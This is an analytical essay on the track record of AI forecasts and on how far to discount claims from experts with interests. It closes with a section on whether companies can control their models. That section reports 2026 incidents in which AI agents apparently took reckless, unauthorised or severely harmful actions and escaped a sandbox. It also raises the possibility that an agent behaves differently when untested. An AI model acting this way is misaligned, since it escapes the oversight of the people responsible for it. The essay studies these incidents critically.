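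The specialists also expected more than the superforecasters did from climate technology, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may well be inclined to expect a lot from new technology, but this inclination made them more accurate in only one of the two fields. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

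The institute did not compare specialists from different AI schools, so the tournament can't show whether supporters of symbolic AI predicted less accurately than supporters of scaling. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* comes closer to testing one community. It describes a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If fear of AI led people to exaggerate its progress, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

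The forecasters' errors mostly did not favour their own approach. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were too high on a programming test, forecasting 88% when the result was 80.9%, and too low on a test of hacking skill, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Their clearest overestimate was of how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They forecast 2%, but only about 0.6% did. People who worry about AI may expect the public to share their worry.

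People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, helped produce this analysis, but its involvement matters little for the benchmark scores, which anyone can look up.

A newer panel has continued to underestimate progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and others, designed to quantify competing views about AI. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR measured 3 hours and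 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

In November METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that task lengths at a 50% success rate were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length at an 80% success rate has grown at that rate since May, it will be about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the panel's forecast. METR has changed its set of tasks since then, so the comparison is rough.

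### How quickly a claim of incapacity expires

Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. If a mathematician correctly said in July 2025 that AI could not solve such problems, a journalist who repeated the remark fourteen months later without its date would be wrong.

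Assessments made in 2026 became outdated even sooner. In the spring, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that the best public models had begun to produce valid proofs of minor theorems. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Live Science, September 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*).

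Few forecasters had expected a Millennium problem to be solved so soon. In 2025, the panel's experts and superforecasters each gave a median probability of about 20% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he said 40%. His forecast depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis's remark that a solution might be a year and a half away. Hassabis had an obvious interest in making AI sound powerful, but if Mayland had dismissed the remark for that reason, he would have ignored his best clue.

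Mayland also took account of the question's rules, which count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, a forecast that will score very well even though AI solved a problem in 2026. A good score can thus reflect careful reading of the rules as much as insight into AI. If the institute accepts a solution by 2030, his 40% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.36 and the panel's 20% forecast about 0.63, where lower is better. If acceptance takes seven years, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the panel will score better.

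### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, became known for a 2021 essay describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of what followed. That is a friendly judgement, since its writer co-authored *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute.

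He and his colleagues have since published several revisions, which use two milestones. One is an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. The other is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Expectation |
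|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 |
| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier; he gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

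AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reminded readers that the group had promised to revise its dates in both directions. The later dates it gave in early 2026 count against the suspicion that it picks the most alarming date, since they made its call for urgent action easier to ignore. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had become somewhat more confident because their methods had improved.

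Three months later they concluded that their model had been wrong. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached about five months earlier than in the original scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%.

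The people best known for predicting fast progress had underestimated it, by their own account. But METR's figure is an estimate, not an observed milestone. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and a figure near the lower end would give little reason to change the forecast's dates. The forecast also assumes that companies do not deliberately slow down. Its authors are asking companies to slow down, and if they succeed, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was right.

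### Limits of the record

Collections of failed predictions over-represent memorable ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and judged four wrong, including Hinton's about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site logs "the loudest public predictions", so its failure rate applies only to those, not to experts' predictions in general. Grading each prediction as a hit or a miss also treats a forecast that comes true a year late the same as Simon and Newell's, which took four times as long as they predicted.

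Forecasters who grade themselves may be too lenient. State of AI Report's *Predictions* covers 78 of the report's own forecasts since 2018 and grades 69 of them. It publishes the reasons for its grades, so readers can dispute them, and it reports accuracy both with and without half credit for partly correct forecasts. The two figures can differ widely. With 30 hits and 20 partial hits out of 69, for example, accuracy would be 58% with half credit and 43% without it.

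The largest claims usually take the longest to check. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting very rapid progress. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* finds that AI met his expectations on benchmarks, but it leaves open the forecasts that his argument for urgency mostly depends on: an American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and superintelligence in the 2030s.

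Forecasts of extinction are the hardest to score, because nobody would be left to check one that came true, and survival is weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1%. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the first expert had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. A listener who began by trusting them equally should then favour the second expert by only about 53% to 47%.

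In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who were most accurate on short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term risk than the rest, with all the correlations close to zero. However, 38 questions may be too few to detect a weak connection, and the next group of questions will not have answers until 2030. There is also reason to expect little connection between forecasting capabilities well and judging danger well. Forecasters could predict many of the test scores by extending a trend line, but they have no trend line for an advanced system's goals or for the people running it, and whether the system can be kept under control depends on both.

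## How much should a reader discount a claim from an interested expert?

An interested expert's unsupported claim deserves little weight, but evidence that anyone can check deserves the same weight no matter who supplies it. Most public statements about AI mix the two, so a reader has to separate them first. This applies equally to people who promote AI, doubt it or fear it.

### Word, argument and result

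A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the company whose AI found it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, but mathematicians outside the company can do that. Outsiders usually can't see how much people helped the AI or how many attempts failed, so they depend on the company's word for both. Claims about how the AI found the proof therefore need a discount, even when the proof in the same announcement doesn't.

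If a reader can follow an argument completely, it hardly matters who wrote it. Minsky and Papert's theorems about the perceptron were correct, although both men wanted to divert money from perceptron research. But experts choose which arguments to present, and a reader may not notice what they have left out. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for laypeople to settle a disputed question themselves, because experts have a significant advantage from their training. Laypeople therefore have to decide how far to believe an expert on many questions about AI.

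### The arithmetic of biased testimony

In a hypothetical set of 200 claims, 100 are true and 100 are false, so each starts with a 50% chance of being true. A neutral expert asserts 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, and denies the rest, so 80% of the claims this expert asserts are true. An expert with an interest in the claims asserts 95 of the true ones and 75 of the false ones, so only 95 of those 170 claims, or 56%, are true.

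| Expert | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Chance it is true after an assertion | Chance it is true after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Interested | 95% | 75% | 56% | 17% |

The last column shows why a statement against interest is valuable. The interested expert denies only 30 of the 200 claims, and only five of those 30 are true. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this idea to foreign policy and argues that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

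The interested expert may know more than the neutral one. Suppose the interested expert privately reaches the right answer five times in six, but also asserts 70% of the claims he or she privately doubts. This produces the 95% and 75% in the table. The neutral expert is right only four times in five but always says what he or she thinks, and is much more useful to listen to. In this example the interested expert never denies a claim he or she believes, so a denial always expresses a private judgement, and that judgement is wrong only one time in six. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) treat expertise and trustworthiness separately in their mathematical model of expert opinion.

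Nobody knows the true percentages for a real expert, but a rough guess is often enough. If the interested expert asserts 95% of true claims and between 60% and 90% of false ones, an assertion raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to between 51% and 61%. The result also depends on the starting chance. A claim that starts at 10% rises to 31% if the neutral expert asserts it and to 12% if the interested expert does.

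It can be hard to tell whether a statement is against the speaker's interest. When Anthropic concluded that its own models had behaved recklessly, it risked losing customers but also strengthened its case for slowing AI development. A concession that everyone can already verify does the speaker almost no harm. The useful test is whether the speaker would probably have kept quiet if the statement had been false.

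### Ten experts from one school

Each independent, neutral expert who asserts a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by four. If the odds start out even, two such experts raise the chance to 94%, and ten raise it to more than 99.999%. Ten experts who rely on the same evidence raise it far less.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves this for the extreme case. Once one expert has asserted a claim, a second changes the odds by a further factor:

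(chance that the second agrees if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that the second agrees if it is false)

If the second expert would agree with the first 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the chance stays at 80%. The same is true of the third expert and the tenth. Even if they agree only 40% of the time, the result is the same as long as the truth of the claim doesn't affect how often they agree. A colleague who checks the first expert's reasoning adds evidence. If this colleague agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 60% when it is false, the factor is 1.5 and the chance rises to 86%.

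The same applies to numerical forecasts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts is as precise as that of 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones, and the average of a thousand is as precise as that of fewer than two.

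Readers seldom know how much the experts' opinions depend on one another. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) consider someone who understands each source separately but not how the sources are related. They prove that when there are two possible actions and two possible states of the world, the best protection against the worst case is to use a single source and ignore the rest. This strategy is too cautious when experts come from rival schools, since they are unlikely to have copied one another. But the result is a good reason not to be impressed by a thousand signatures on an open letter, since the signatories all agreed to one text and may have relied on the same few reports.

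Agreement between experts with opposite interests is much stronger evidence. Suppose one expert gains if people believe a claim, with the percentages in the table, and another gains equally if people reject it. The second expert asserts the claim only 25% of the time when it is true and 5% when it is false. If they reach their views independently and both assert it, the chance that it is true rises from 50% to 86%. If each takes the side that serves their interest, the two statements cancel out and the chance stays at 50%. A reader therefore learns very little from the mere fact that the founder of a world-model company and the head of a language-model company disagree about language models.

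### Goldman's five tests

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Some of these are much more useful than others for judging claims about AI.

A reader who can't judge the arguments can still see whether each expert answers the other's objections. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, such a reader could see that Lawsen corrected his miscalculation of the output limit, while Apple's group never plainly admitted that some of its puzzles had no solution. Goldman warns against relying on quick and fluent answers, which may show only that someone is a practised debater. Written exchanges are therefore a better guide than televised ones.

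Agreement among experts is useful if a survey measured it, but not if one expert is describing the field. In 2022, language researchers guessed that nearly three times as many of their colleagues had great faith in scaling as actually did. Even a good survey counts people rather than independent lines of evidence, and members of a school may all have learned the same arguments from the same teachers.

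Credentials are almost useless for choosing between the most famous experts. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the same prize for related work, yet they disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. Credentials do help exclude people who know little about the subject, if the qualification fits the question. A prize for work on neural networks does not qualify someone in computer security or in forecasting what governments will do.

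An expert's interests are often easy to identify, but in AI both sides usually have them. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one person's financial stake, because outsiders can't detect it by asking another member. He suggests that researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funds may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. Rival schools are useful because each has a motive to look for the other's exaggerations.

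Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only someone with special knowledge can predict a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Anyone can check forecasts of benchmark scores in the same way, though few well-known AI experts have made enough precise ones for their accuracy to be calculated. Even a good record of this kind would be weak evidence of how well a person judges danger.

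### Mistakes in discounting

Most people notice the interests of experts they disagree with more readily than those of experts they like. The effect can be large. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely, then hears three independent experts on each side, all equally biased towards their own side. Their statements should cancel out. But if the reader likes the three who support the claim, treats them as neutral and discounts only the others, the claim will appear 97% likely. The reader was right to discount the opposing experts, but should have discounted the supporting ones in the same way.

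Another mistake is to treat an expert's motive as evidence that the claim is false. In the arithmetic above, a biased expert's assertion never reduced the chance that the claim was true. It would reduce that chance only if the expert were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. LeCun's company gives a reader reason to give less weight to what he says about language models, but no reason to conclude that they will succeed.

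A reader can also discount expert claims too heavily. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not much more likely to be true than novices' are. This is a fair warning about long-range forecasts, since individual specialists in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity failed to beat simple rules such as extending a trend. But experts also describe what existing systems do and how they work, and they know more about those subjects than novices do. A reader who ignores all experts is not neutral either, because they still rely on their first impressions and their friends' beliefs.

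### Does it help to declare an interest?

Journals, broadcasters and governments often ask experts to declare their interests so that listeners can make allowances. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes two experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which disclosure made things worse.

In the first, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Some acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's suggestion and earned more for an accurate estimate. When the advisers also earned more for accurate estimates, their suggestions averaged $16.48. When the advisers earned more for high estimates, their suggestions averaged $20.16 if the estimators didn't know about this conflict and $24.16 if the estimators were told about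 it in a note in large type.

In the coin experiment, people tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. The second experiment avoided this weakness by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which averaged about $190,000. The advisers had extra information, including the prices of comparable houses, and each worked with the same estimator for all four rounds. Advisers who had to disclose how they were paid wrote the disclosure by hand.

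| | Same interests, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Average estimate | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's average pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made the estimators more suspicious, and they departed further from the advice. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $19,000, which more than offset this. The small rise in the average estimate could be due to chance, but the estimators also lost more than a third of their pay, which probably was not.

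Cain suggests that advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure because they expect listeners to discount the advice, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. People also struggle to ignore a number they have heard, even when they know it is unreliable.

Other researchers have found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduces bias when advisers have reputations to protect or listeners can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In some of them, advisers knew the narrow range containing the right answer, and listeners could later see that the advice fell outside it. In medicine, their main concern, a biased doctor usually believes the advice and can plausibly defend it.

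Unlike the estimators' advisers, AI experts have public reputations and rivals who answer them. But anyone who predicts human-level AI or extinction without giving a date can plausibly defend the prediction for decades. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In AI, though, experts compete for attention as well as for a reputation for accuracy, and exaggeration can help them get attention. A declaration of interest is still useful because it helps readers see where to look for independent evidence, but neither the declaration nor the speaker's evident honesty in making it is a reason to be less cautious.

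### What would change the expert's mind?

Experts who say in advance what would change their minds give a reader something to check later. They can do this by making a bet, agreeing on a test with an opponent, or letting someone else evaluate the claim.

A bet requires exact terms and makes exaggeration costly. Jackel and Vapnik's bets at Bell Labs, for example, had dates and a witness. But the stake was two dinners, and a founder with a company to protect could easily afford to lose a much larger bet. If the bet is on extinction, nobody could collect the winnings. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years could instead accept $1,000 now and repay more in ten years if everyone is still alive. Ignoring ordinary interest, a fair repayment would be $1,111, since 90% of $1,111 is $1,000. That adds only about 1% a year to the interest on an ordinary loan, so accepting the terms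 would show little about what the borrower believes.

Opponents who agree on a test beforehand can't easily dismiss it as unfair when they lose. The consciousness researchers in the Cogitate experiment did this, and some of each theory's predictions failed. But opponents may agree only on tests that neither side thinks very important. In the eight-week debate on AI risk, learning the answer to the best question was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only 5%.

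Independent evaluation works even if the experts refuse to cooperate with each other. DARPA's speech contests settled an argument because the competitors did not do the scoring. But evaluators of today's models have their own interests. They choose which abilities and dangers to look for, and they may need a company's permission to examine its most advanced systems. Independent evaluation is usually the best of the three for claims about what AI can do now. It helps with predictions only if the expert has first said which result would count against the prediction.

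### "Language models are a dead end"

LeCun has made this claim in several forms. Dina reported in July 2026 that he considers large language models a dead end. In Seoul in October, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 based on a Korea Herald report. At the end of November, IT之家 reported that he said training on written data alone can never produce human-level intelligence.

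The November claim is much narrower than the one from July. It could be true without harming the leading companies, because they also train models on images and sound. To call language models a dead end, LeCun also has to show that adding images and sound won't be enough. None of the three claims has a deadline.

People can check some of the evidence without trusting any expert. The proofs of 2026 show that systems built on language models are not a dead end for mathematics. LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and programming because, he says, they involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. This concession goes against his interest, but it adds little evidence because other people can check those abilities directly.

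He also points to what machines can't yet do. In Seoul he said that nobody had built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. This is a reasonable argument that machines need a better understanding of the physical world. But it counts against every school, since world models had not produced such a robot or car either. The teenager has also had years of experience of moving objects, and a company could train a language model on video as well.

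The founder of AMI held this view before he had a company, so he is very probably sincere. But he would almost certainly keep saying it if the evidence were mixed, so his word alone should move a reader from 50% to perhaps 56%. Many researchers without a stake in AMI share his doubts about scaling, including 76% of those who answered the AAAI's question. However, they answered before the results of 2026. Researchers at the leading laboratories, who have the opposite interest, also see fewer obstacles. His record is another reason for some caution about the word "never", because language models soon learned something that he said in 2022 no text could teach them.

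A reader who began undecided about whether language models can lead to human-level AI therefore has little reason to move far in either direction. It makes sense to fund alternatives such as AMI, but it would be rash to plan on language models stalling. LeCun could make his claim much more useful by naming a task and a date. For example, he might predict that by the end of 2028 no system built around a language model will learn to drive in an unfamiliar city after 20 hours of practice. He would also have to say how much of the system could be a world model before he counted its success as support for his own view.

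### "Their makers cannot control them"

People who hear warnings like Bengio's and Coxon's may conclude that AI companies cannot control their models. That claim could mean that the companies have sometimes failed to control them, that they can't do so reliably now, or that nobody will ever be able to control a much more intelligent system.

The failures of 2026 are well established. According to Constantin, LeCun blames them on poor oversight and system design, but he does not dispute that they happened. His agreement with Bengio on this point is weaker evidence than it seems, because both men offer alternatives to what the big laboratories build and benefit when people trust those laboratories less. The companies' own admissions are better evidence, since a company is very unlikely to invent a break-in that exposes it to investigation.

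There is also good evidence that control is unreliable. In Anthropic's replays of its most serious incident, a reminder of the rules usually failed to stop the model once three more turns had passed. This evidence calls for some discount because Anthropic produced it, but most of the company's commercial interests favoured a more reassuring result. The UK AI Security Institute's incident is a useful check, because outsiders ran the test and a leaky sandbox was not the cause. But Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions much less often in simulation than the older one did. The improvement may not carry over to real systems, but it is a reason not to assume that control is impossible.

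No incident so far can show whether people will be able to control superintelligence, so a reader has to rely on arguments and trust. Koçak and colleagues set out the premises on each side. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. If he is right, nobody can guarantee safety, but disaster could still be unlikely. People fly in aircraft without such a guarantee. His argument also needs the premise that a single failure would be fatal, which LeCun disputes.

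LeCun replies that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that breakthroughs in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Neither argument settles the matter. Past countermeasures usually came after some damage, which would be too late if the first serious failure could be irreversible. Quick spread might also give more people access to a dangerous system.

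Testimony doesn't settle whether anyone could control a superintelligence either. Bengio and LeCun each have a stake in the answer, and if their biases are about equally strong, Bengio's assertion and LeCun's denial cancel out. Hinton has no competing product, so his warning deserves more weight than Bengio's. But the superforecasters had no AI school to defend either, and they thought catastrophe very unlikely. A reader can accept that AI companies do not yet control their agents reliably and still be very unsure whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

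Both men could say what would change their minds. LeCun could specify how well isolated a system must be before he would blame the agent for an escape. Bengio could name a rate of unauthorised actions that he would accept as evidence of control, and have outside evaluators measure it. Confirming a low rate would take a great many tests. If an agent completed 1,000 independent test runs without an unauthorised action, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million real tasks would produce 3,000 unauthorised actions. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
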